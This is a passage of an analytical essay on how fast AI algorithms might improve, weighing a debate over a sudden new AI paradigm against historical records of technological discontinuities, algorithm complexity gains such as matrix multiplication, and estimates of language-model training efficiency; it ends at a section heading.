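At the end of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes explains that he cares about past gains in language models because of an older debate. One side holds that people working on a machine learning problem very rapidly get close to the maximum efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that a great many improvements remain, which will take many thousands of person-years to find and will together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

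Byrnes loosely associates the quick-ceiling school with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In 2018 Christiano wrote that if smart graduate students from 1990 had the non-AI technology of 2017 and a big budget, they would soon nearly match the best AI of 2017 in its main areas. He thought it plausible that twenty good students could do it in three years. Byrnes belongs to the same school but makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which people stop refining an approach and try a different one. He thinks these shifts can be hard to discover.

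Someone who thinks there are few improvements to find may also expect sudden progress, because fewer improvements could mean less time between the first working version of a new kind of AI and a very powerful one. The world would get years of steady improvement and plenty of warning if that transition took thousands of person-years of refinement, but there may be only months if the available improvements can be made quickly.

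Byrnes cites the history of language models as support for the quick ceiling. He estimates that since 2018, better learning algorithms have made training perhaps 10× more efficient, not counting the transformer itself and a corrected balance between model size and data. He had put the figure at 3–5× until commenters pointed to innovations he had left out. One of them objected that the field had produced more than forty, while his main source had tested only six. The estimate is therefore uncertain, and Byrnes calls this kind of analogy weak evidence either way. He also notes that image recognition, which he had not checked, might look different. It probably does, since the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured there took seven years, which suggests that the field did not reach its ceiling quickly.

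Another commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson about the speed of AI progress, arguing that if better algorithms have brought only modest gains, AI that automates research on a fixed stock of chips will probably reach a limit before the feedback loop gets going. Both inferences are reasonable. Small algorithmic gains in language models weaken the case based on automated research and strengthen Byrnes's, which is a good reason not to treat the two as one argument.

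Byrnes thinks the paradigm he expects would differ from language models in two ways that make a sudden rise more likely. It would not get its abilities from training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting better data. If implemented efficiently, it would also need very little computation to go from nothing to human-level ability, so researchers could test ideas much faster than they can now.

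### The climb after a new paradigm

Byrnes has in mind a paradigm that would learn roughly as the human brain does. He thinks the brain's abilities come from a fairly simple core method of learning, which is very different from how language models learn from text. In what he calls a "foom and doom" scenario ("foom" is slang for an explosive rise in ability), the new approach gets little attention until it does something impressive that language models can't. He guesses that reaching superintelligence from there would take only 0–30 person-years of research, and sixty people could do thirty person-years of work in six months.

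Byrnes bases his argument for such a small number partly on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself instead of copying people. Such a system has to learn from scratch, and Byrnes thinks that reaching a skilled human level is most of the work. As a rough illustration, a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to above the best in 25 hours of one training run. Byrnes adds that if the builders of the new AI got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

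He concedes that when a technology could make someone very rich, it is rather rare for a sudden breakthrough to unlock massive new abilities that people could have had years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The concession is compatible with his case, which needs only one such event. But his case also requires that the new paradigm exists, that human researchers can reach it, and that progress afterwards is quick and cheap. Few of his colleagues share his expectation. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

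Greenblatt, who gives even odds to a software-only singularity, disagrees with him. He says his disagreement doesn't depend much on whether language models will reach superintelligence. His main objection is that people would build worse versions of the new paradigm before they built the good one. They would combine these versions with language models and run them on enormous clusters, where an inefficient method first becomes useful. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He expects the transition to take six months to a few years, possibly a decade.

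He also denies that a technology with a simple core must be quick to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, he says, but they still took many years of research to reach their present state. This is probably the strongest point against the figure of 0–30 person-years, because language models are the one case that everybody in the debate has watched from start to finish.

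The two also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could let a brain-like system learn from human examples as well, which would give them useful but limited systems early on. Byrnes replies that forced imitation would hinder such a system, much as a person would learn less if they automatically repeated whatever they heard. He compares language models to pre-AlphaGo Go programs, which played decently until a better method overtook them. Greenblatt answers that this comparison works against Byrnes because it suggests that language models will automate a good deal of human work first, and that the new method will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans.

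Another commenter argued that the brain's method probably consists of separate innovations, perhaps twenty, because natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful. Each innovation would therefore improve an AI that had only some of the others. Someone else objected that copying is different from evolving. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

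Whether breakthroughs could be rapid and repeated depends partly on the number of pieces. Suppose there are twenty, each worth at least a threefold gain, and researchers take five years to find them all. That would be four breakthroughs a year for five years, which meets the working standard. This is the slower world that Byrnes's critics describe. In Byrnes's own scenario, the same gains would arrive within months, leaving the new paradigm close to its ceiling.

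## How often technologies have jumped far ahead of trend

Hanson thinks innovation comes mostly in small steps, and Byrnes can list a few exceptions, but a base rate needs a count. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tried to produce one. Over about five years, its researchers put together historical records for 38 measures of technology, from the height of the tallest building to the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They looked for points where a measure suddenly got far ahead of its earlier trend. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that each moved some measure forward by more than a century of progress at the old rate. (She gives the number of trends as 37 in her introduction and 38 later on.)

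### Choosing trends and measuring jumps

AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty, and some came from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts then looked for related measures with usable data, leaving out any that someone could construct just to contain a jump. It never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. The sample is heavily skewed towards abrupt technologies, as AI Impacts points out.

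The size of a jump is the number of years by which a new record arrived early. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the average yearly progress up to the previous record.
2. Divide the new gain by that rate, which gives the years of progress it represents.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous record.

A result above ten years counts as a discontinuity, and a result above a hundred years counts as a large one. Because of the subtraction, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend in one jump does not count as a discontinuity.

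Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are one example. The first, mercury, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, that worked at 93 kelvin. This gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so the discontinuity was about 140 years.

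That number depends on AI Impacts' choice to assume that the record had been rising in a straight line. If it had instead been growing by a fixed 2.9% or so a year, the same ceramic was only about 33 years early, which would make it a moderate discontinuity rather than a large one.

Many measured jumps also come from records too patchy for forecasters to have reasonably trusted the trend. A researcher therefore judged each case by eye and called it "robust" if it clearly broke from an established trend. The Eiffel Tower was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the calculated trend, but it isn't on the robust list because record heights had hardly changed for millennia, leaving little trend to break. Grace wouldn't be surprised if more work added or removed one or two entries from the list of ten, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

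### The ten large jumps

The years in this table come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020. The last column compares each new record with the one before.

| Event | Measure | Years early | New record ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | 4.8 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | about 5 |
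| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 | about 2,400 |
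| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | 35 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and 48 more caused smaller or less clear jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Most progress therefore came in other ways, even in a sample that people picked for its jumps. This fits Hanson's view, though Grace still came to think that large jumps are more common than she had believed.

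The last two columns of the table measure different things. The George Washington Bridge less than doubled the record span, but it was more than a century ahead of trend because bridges had been getting longer so slowly. AI improves much faster, so a jump has to be much larger to put it the same number of years ahead. If training efficiency improves 4× a year, a ten-year jump would require a millionfold gain. By AI Impacts' method, three threefold breakthroughs in one year would not amount to even a moderate discontinuity.

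A commenter on a later essay about discontinuities made the same point by imagining a secret American project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The project would have spent ten thousand times as much, but at the rate AI computation was then growing, it would have been slightly under four years ahead. The catalogue of large jumps is therefore a poor guide to how often threefold gains occur in AI. It is more useful for judging a scenario like Byrnes's, in which a new paradigm quickly moves far ahead of the old trend.

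### Thresholds and neglected measures

Several of the ten jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before its progress showed up in the record. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when aeroplanes appeared in 1903. The Wright brothers' first machine could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. No aeroplane had the range to cross without stopping until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement in speed entered the transatlantic record all at once.

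Missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start out very fast to cover the distance. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of at least about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The fastest aircraft in the payload record at the time flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to make the crossing had to break the record by a huge margin. She adds that anyone who had followed the increase in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but new physics and a sudden increase in spending contributed as well.

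Other jumps happened because someone badly wanted something that nobody had cared much about before. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years. The altitude reached by the Paris Gun's shells was a side effect of building a weapon to frighten Parisians.

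Grace's figures show the same tendency. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Broader measures of value were smoother, or at least harder to assess. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive power per weight, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph was slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

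Training efficiency looks more like the smoother measures than like the size of ships, because companies spend heavily on improving it and any saving is valuable. Grace's list of unanswered questions includes whether such effort makes jumps rarer. The two AI trends in the investigation had no discontinuity of more than ten years. The best chess program's rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from one point four years ahead of trend. AlexNet was a few years ahead of trend in image recognition, but the investigators had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

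### Whether jumps came in succession

Only two of the 38 trends had more than one large robust jump, and none had three. These two were the speed of military payloads, which jumped in 1919 and 1957, and the speed of a short transatlantic message. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks, and it took eight years to lay one that lasted, mostly for lack of support. The project's backers had the same basic idea throughout, so the cables are a weak precedent for a run of separate breakthroughs.

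Superconductors come closer to a series of rapid jumps. A ceramic discovered in 1986 was 26 years ahead of trend, a related one in 1987 was 140 years ahead, and another soon afterwards was ten years ahead. By 1988 the record temperature for superconductivity was about 125 kelvin, although physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out anything much above 30. Only the 140-year jump counts as robust. The others came from the same family of materials, which researchers had found by trying oxides instead of the usual metal alloys. This resembles what Byrnes expects from a new paradigm, in which one hard discovery makes several easy ones possible.

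The height of the Egyptian pyramids also rose quickly. Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, the last of which reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Ship size seems at first to have had far more jumps than any of these. Between 1637 and 1876, the largest Royal Navy ships registered eleven discontinuities in tonnage and six in weight. All of them disappear if the researchers fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a particular date. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early instead of about 400. A long series of jumps can simply mean that progress was accelerating and that the forecaster kept extending the wrong curve. (The hyperbola pointed to ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s. In fact it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great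 Eastern*.)

AI Impacts' method also makes long runs of breakthroughs hard to find. After two surprisingly large advances in a row, the researchers usually start a new and steeper trend, and later advances then look normal. A sustained run would therefore appear mainly as a change in the growth rate. Grace found sharp changes in growth rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Growth in superconducting temperatures went from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7, and growth in airspeed records from 16 miles an hour a year to 129. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a large jump should make a forecaster expect more fast progress, even though a second jump of the same size is rare.

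### Poor first versions and fast improvement

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa tried to describe what usually happens around jumps far ahead of trend. He worked on the investigation and drew most of his examples from it.

His best-supported pattern is that the first version of a new technology nearly always has little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first non-stop flight across it ended in a crash landing in Ireland, and the first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Inventors reach a milestone soonest by ignoring everything it doesn't require. The builders of the first transatlantic aeroplane, for example, started with a bomber and gave up its ability to carry bombs.

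Fast improvement often follows because the first version leaves many easy improvements undone. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, while steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The peak intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, a total increase of more than a billionfold. That is 4× a year, the same rate that Amodei guessed for AI algorithms. Very fast progress has therefore lasted for over a decade, at least on one technical measure. Korzekwa thinks this pattern is weaker than the one about first versions, and gives computer hardware as a counterexample, since it improved smoothly through several changes of underlying technology.

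The poor first versions fit what Greenblatt expects from a new paradigm, while the rapid improvement afterwards fits what Byrnes expects. The timing favours Greenblatt, because even the laser's rapid improvement took years. Nuclear weapons are a major exception to the pattern of poor first versions. Their builders worked in secret, in a hurry and with extremely scarce material, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa thinks a multi-billion-dollar state project could make the first version of a new AI capability similarly powerful.

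He also found that lesser-known advances usually came shortly before a famous one, which often shrank or removed the apparent jump. Penicillin, for instance, followed a drug so much better than earlier treatments that people called it a "magic bullet". Finally, experts tended to disagree about what would work until someone demonstrated it. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the first bomb to fail entirely. This disagreement is only weak support for Byrnes's minority view, because Korzekwa looked at advances that succeeded, and many disputed ideas fail.

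Korzekwa didn't test the patterns statistically, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. His sample also has the same bias as the investigation, because most of the technologies in it were candidates for a discontinuity.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He had already looked for jumps in ship size and round-the-world travel time, in work related to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. This time he took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities, then read about each one and judged whether it had ever jumped.

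The raw data that Sempere (2020) published in *Added techprior database* match his totals. He marked 19 technologies as having a discontinuity, 13 as possibly having one, and 18 as probably not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the sample, though he marked one of these, the transistor, as only a "maybe" for discontinuity. The list also includes condoms, roller coasters, and perpetual motion machines, the last of which made no progress.

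The 24% figure is high for a list that wasn't chosen for its jumps, but it isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 32% because Sempere mostly read Wikipedia articles and used his judgement, without measuring a trend. He attributes the big jump in aviation to the Wright brothers being "more analytical and capable than any before them", and the one in radar to extremely fast wartime development. He admits that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. He guesses that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

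That guess has some support. A member of AI Impacts replied that the group had investigated eight of the fifty, including seven that Sempere considered plausibly big, and had found large, robust discontinuities in three. Applying three in seven to Sempere's 12 gives about 5 in 50, or 10%. But eight overlapping cases is a very small sample. The member also pointed out that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they would almost certainly contain a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare in any one line of work.

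Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that anyone who searches enough archives can find a measure on which an event looks gradual. Sempere replied that he hadn't been doing that, and had counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it in steps. The objection is more of a problem for AI Impacts, whose results depend on the measure. But a determined person can also find a measure on which almost anything looks sudden.

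### A rate for each trend

AI Impacts calculated the yearly rate of large robust jumps for each trend. These rates averaged 0.001, or about one jump in a thousand years. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was 0.002. Pooling all the years of all the trends instead lowers the rate of discontinuities to about 0.0002 a year, because a few trends go back thousands of years with very little data.

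Sempere's yearly rate depends just as much on the date he counts from. If he counts from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump is 1,055 years. He preferred to leave out printing and count from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, which shortens the wait to 88 years. That gives a rate of about 1% a year, five times AI Impacts' figure for trends that jumped, but it applies only to technologies that jump. Multiplying it by his 8–10% figure for large robust jumps gives about 0.1% a year.

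About 0.1% a year is therefore a reasonable starting rate for a large, clear jump in one trend that a forecaster has named in advance. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar trends because of how it chose the trends it studied, though its researchers may have missed some jumps. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a rate of perhaps 2% a year if one happens at all. He says he had no principled way to make that adjustment, and that his rates might apply only while people do the research.

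Turning 0.1% into a yearly rate for AI as a whole requires deciding how many trends AI contains. If it had a hundred independent measures, one of them would make a large jump every ten years on average. But the measures aren't independent, so one advance can cause several jumps, as when a single pyramid broke the trend in three records of height. People can also define more measures at any time. A jump on one test may mean little for the field, as with InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions. At 4× a year, a 3,900× gain is about six years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity.

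## How fast algorithms improved in the rest of computing, and where proofs set a floor

Algorithms for sorting a list or searching a map are much more like AI software than ships and superconductors are. Textbooks and research papers record when each algorithm appeared and how many steps it takes. For some of these problems, mathematicians have also proved the minimum number of steps any algorithm needs, so we can calculate how much room for improvement is left.

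### Large steps, then none

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It groups algorithms by the problem they solve, which gives 113 families that textbook authors considered important enough to discuss. It covers only exact algorithms, which always find the right answer, so it leaves out most of machine learning.

A new algorithm counted as an improvement if it lowered the family's complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with the problem size, n. Doubling n makes a method that needs n² steps take four times as long, but one that needs n steps takes only twice as long. The gain from switching to the faster method therefore grows with n. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest match to a given item, Sherry and Thompson put the total gain at 15× for a hundred items and about 4 million× for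 a hundred million items.

| Problem size | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because the first algorithm took exponential time (each extra item multiplied the number of steps) and a later one did not. At 15% a year, the median family would take about eight years to improve threefold, while AI training would take less than ten months at Amodei's 4× a year.

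These yearly averages spread a few large steps over many years. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, for a total of 163 across all the problems in the survey, or about two a year since 1940.

Some improvements came in quick succession. The maximum subarray problem is to find the unbroken stretch of a list of n numbers that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took n³ steps. Within two years there were algorithms that took n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found one that takes n. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of roughly 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20. The complexity can't go any lower, because an algorithm has to read all n numbers to be sure of the answer. Another problem, arranging records so that the most popular ones are quickest to look up, went from exponential time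 to n³ and then to n log n in 1971 alone, and the n log n algorithm is still the best exact method.

This early burst of gains is roughly what Byrnes expects from a new paradigm. A single family cannot improve nearly enough to meet the working standard for rapid and repeated breakthroughs, so a field that meets it has to keep finding new problems or new ways of posing old ones.

In computing, researchers also opened up fewer new problems over time. They started 23 new algorithm families in the 1970s and improved 34% of the existing ones, but both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson aren't sure why. Some algorithms were already as good as they could be, and for others the easy discoveries may have run out, which would fit Thorstad's fishing argument. Researchers may also have moved on to approximate methods, in which case the slowdown is partly a result of the survey leaving those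 methods out.

### Smoother progress in whole programs

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at programs people use for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of all progress.

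Progress in these domains was mostly steady from one year to the next. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half of the gain, and Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades. One exception was in chess, where nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared.

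Grace and the later survey seem to disagree about whether algorithms improve smoothly, and the satisfiability results suggest why. Grace compared the best times for 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, usually two years apart. On average, the later programs took 35% less time. But the reductions for individual problems were spread almost evenly between zero and nearly 100%, which implies that perhaps three in ten problems were solved at least three times faster. The average therefore improved gradually even though the times for many problems fell sharply. AI training efficiency is also an average over many tasks, so a smooth trend doesn't rule out breakthroughs on some of them.

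Grace warned that her sample probably exaggerates progress, because people publicise the algorithms that improve most. A report that was apparently trying to win support for one kind of physics simulation said that algorithms had made it ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while hardware had made it only a thousand times faster. Planning software that doubled in speed every year also attracted attention because it had improved so much. In factoring, Grace couldn't separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware, because record-setters had also increased their computing time about ten-thousand-fold.

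Algorithms and hardware have contributed oddly similar amounts. One possible explanation, from a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, is that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and better hardware lets researchers try more of them. If so, part of the historical gain from algorithms depended on growing computing power, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips shouldn't expect algorithms to improve as quickly. The post presents this explanation as one that fits the pattern, and proposes ways to test it.

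### The floor under sorting

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a certain kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. The best-known example applies to algorithms that sort a list by comparing two items at a time.

Three items can be in six possible orders. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and some lists will need a third. With n items there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them. A method that always works therefore needs

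k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Comparing every pair of items would take 500 billion. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and repeatedly merges them, never needs more than about 19 million, roughly 26,000 times fewer. No future comparison method can reduce that worst case by more than about 2.5%.

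The proof applies only to methods that compare items. If the items are whole numbers in a small range, a program can count how often each number occurs and write them out in order. The number of steps in this method, called counting sort, grows only in proportion to n. Researchers got below the floor by changing the problem slightly, which is why Sherry and Thompson put such methods in a separate family.

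### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The product of two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, has n² entries. The method taught in school needs n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of blocks, and each block as a smaller grid, so the saving repeats at every level. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices this way takes about n^2.807 multiplications. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the count as 282 million instead of 1,074 million, a reduction by a factor of 3.8.

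Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. The last column below shows how much each reduction in the best proven exponent would save for matrices with 10,000 rows if nothing else changed.

| Period | Best proven exponent | Nominal saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 3 → 2.807 | 5.9× |
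| 1978–1979 | 2.807 → 2.780 | 1.3× |
| 1981 | 2.780 → 2.496 | 14× |
| 1986–1990 | 2.496 → 2.3755 | 3.0× |
| 1990 to August 2026 | 2.3755 → 2.3712 | 1.04× |
| October 2026 | 2.3712 → 2.25 | 3.1× |

Between 1990 and August 2026 there were eight new records, together worth about 4%. All eight used the laser method, a technique for extracting many separate matrix products from one algebraic identity, and all used an identity that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. Mathematicians proved that the usual way of analysing the laser method could never get the exponent below 2.3725 with this identity. Duan, Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing*, reached 2.371866 by analysing it differently. But Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, cite another proof that no analysis of the laser method can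 get below 2.3078 with this identity, a limit researchers had been slowly approaching for about a decade.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its AI models that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), the proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the 1990 identity, so the 2.3078 limit didn't apply to it. The exponent fell 28 times as far in this step as it had in the previous 36 years. The result looks solid because other mathematicians have reached it by their own methods. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gives an explicit algorithm, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extend the bound to every number system in which division works. The new approach may not be able to lower the exponent further, though, because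 *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that no combination of the ingredients in its own version can give an exponent below 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI made the much stronger claim that no algorithm of any kind can bring the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, below 9/4. The journalist Markus Kasanmascheff reported in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI had encoded the exponent proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. He added that a search had found no published assessment by outside mathematicians as of 26 November. In December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* still described confirmation as pending. The claim calls for caution because OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October over a sign error, as Xataka mentions, and because the mathematician Zhi-Wei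 Sun claimed in September that ω is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

In August 2026, the gap between the best known exponent for matrix multiplication and the known floor of 2 nominally left room for a speedup of about 30× on matrices with 10,000 rows. If OpenAI is right, there was only room for about 3×.

### Why a better exponent may save nothing

None of the records since 1990 has made matrix multiplication faster in practice. The exponent ω describes how the number of steps grows, but the number itself is c × n^ω, where the constant c depends on the method. Clever methods for multiplying matrices tend to have enormous constants. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of the 1990 algorithm or its successors.

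If a method with exponent 2.25 had a constant a million times larger than Strassen's, it would be faster only when n^0.557 exceeded a million, which happens at about 58 billion rows, or more than 10²¹ entries. Matrices in large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. The factor of a million is hypothetical, but *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's mathematical papers, notes that the proof of the 9/4 exponent gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

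Even if the constants had stayed the same, the improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent between 1990 and August 2026 would have been too small to matter in practice. A matrix would have needed about 10¹¹⁰ rows before the better exponent made multiplication three times faster, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Strassen's own method is practical, and some software libraries use it for large matrices. Researchers are still looking for savings on small matrices, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

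Matrix multiplication is unusual in this respect. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families they studied. The improvements were almost the same size as those calculated from complexity alone. They caution that the families they couldn't reconstruct may be more complicated, and so more likely to have large constants.

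### Whether learning systems run out of room

Nobody has proved a comparably tight floor for training an AI model. A lower bound needs an exact statement of the task, and "write good English" and "reason well" are not exact. A few weak floors are obvious, since a program has to read whatever data it learns from, but they don't determine how much data it needs or how much computation it should use on each piece.

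The lack of a known floor is poor evidence that algorithms can still improve a great deal. Mathematicians had known since Strassen that ω might be as low as 2, and many hoped it was. If OpenAI's November proof holds up, the algorithms they were looking for can't exist. AI training could also have an unproven floor not far below today's methods.

However, AI developers have more freedom than people who design exact algorithms. A sorting program must produce one particular list, while a language model only has to perform well, and developers can change the network, the data or the training objective to improve it. Counting sort avoids the limit on comparison sorting in one special case by using a different method, and AI developers can routinely change methods in this way. The transformer, for example, replaced the LSTM's calculation with a different one that gave better results for the same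 amount of computation.

This makes it risky to treat a slowdown as a sign that a limit is near. Grace found that machine learning's progress in percentage accuracy was diminishing steeply, though percentages exaggerate such a slowdown because no score can exceed 100%. She also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that vision and language software tended to level off well below human ability. That October, AlexNet had an error rate of about 15% on an image-recognition test where its rivals had rates of about 25%, and language models have since far exceeded the plateaus Davis described. Those plateaus were limits of the methods in use at the time, just as 2.3078 is a limit of the laser method.

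So the lesson from exact algorithms applies only partly to AI. Large gains from one approach probably run out, but a plateau in AI is less likely to be permanent because researchers are free to replace the approach. The pace of breakthroughs then depends on how often they find a new one. In matrix multiplication, the wait for a new approach after 1990 was 36 years, although the problem was famous and progress was easy to measure. AI has far more researchers and more ways to change the problem, so its waits should be shorter, but several large breakthroughs a year would require either new approaches in quick succession or a single approach that yields many large gains.

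## What drove past gains in machine learning: a few large innovations, many small ones, or more data and compute

No single number tracks progress in language models the way the exponent does in matrix multiplication. By most estimates, developers made training language models thousands of times more efficient in about a decade, but researchers disagree about how. The gains could have come from a few large inventions or many small ones. Better training data may account for much of the improvement, and some of it may be a side effect of larger training runs.

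### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) and covers 2012 to 2023. Its dataset contains results for more than 400 models, about 231 of which came with enough information to use. For each model, it lists the publication date, the number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D) and the loss (L). Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here in Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection.

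They started from a known formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the data. To allow for progress, they assumed that each parameter became more useful at a steady yearly rate g, and each piece of data at a steady yearly rate h. After t years, N in the formula becomes N × e^(gt) and D becomes D × e^(ht). Training computation is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

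The computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, by the fitted estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3× a year. Of the roughly ninety versions of the formula tested, the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median halving time of 7.8 months.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to about 22,000×. Physical training computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even by this estimate, larger training runs contributed more than better methods. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. Their method assumes steady progress, so it can't show whether the gains came in jumps. It also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

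### Why later estimates are so far apart

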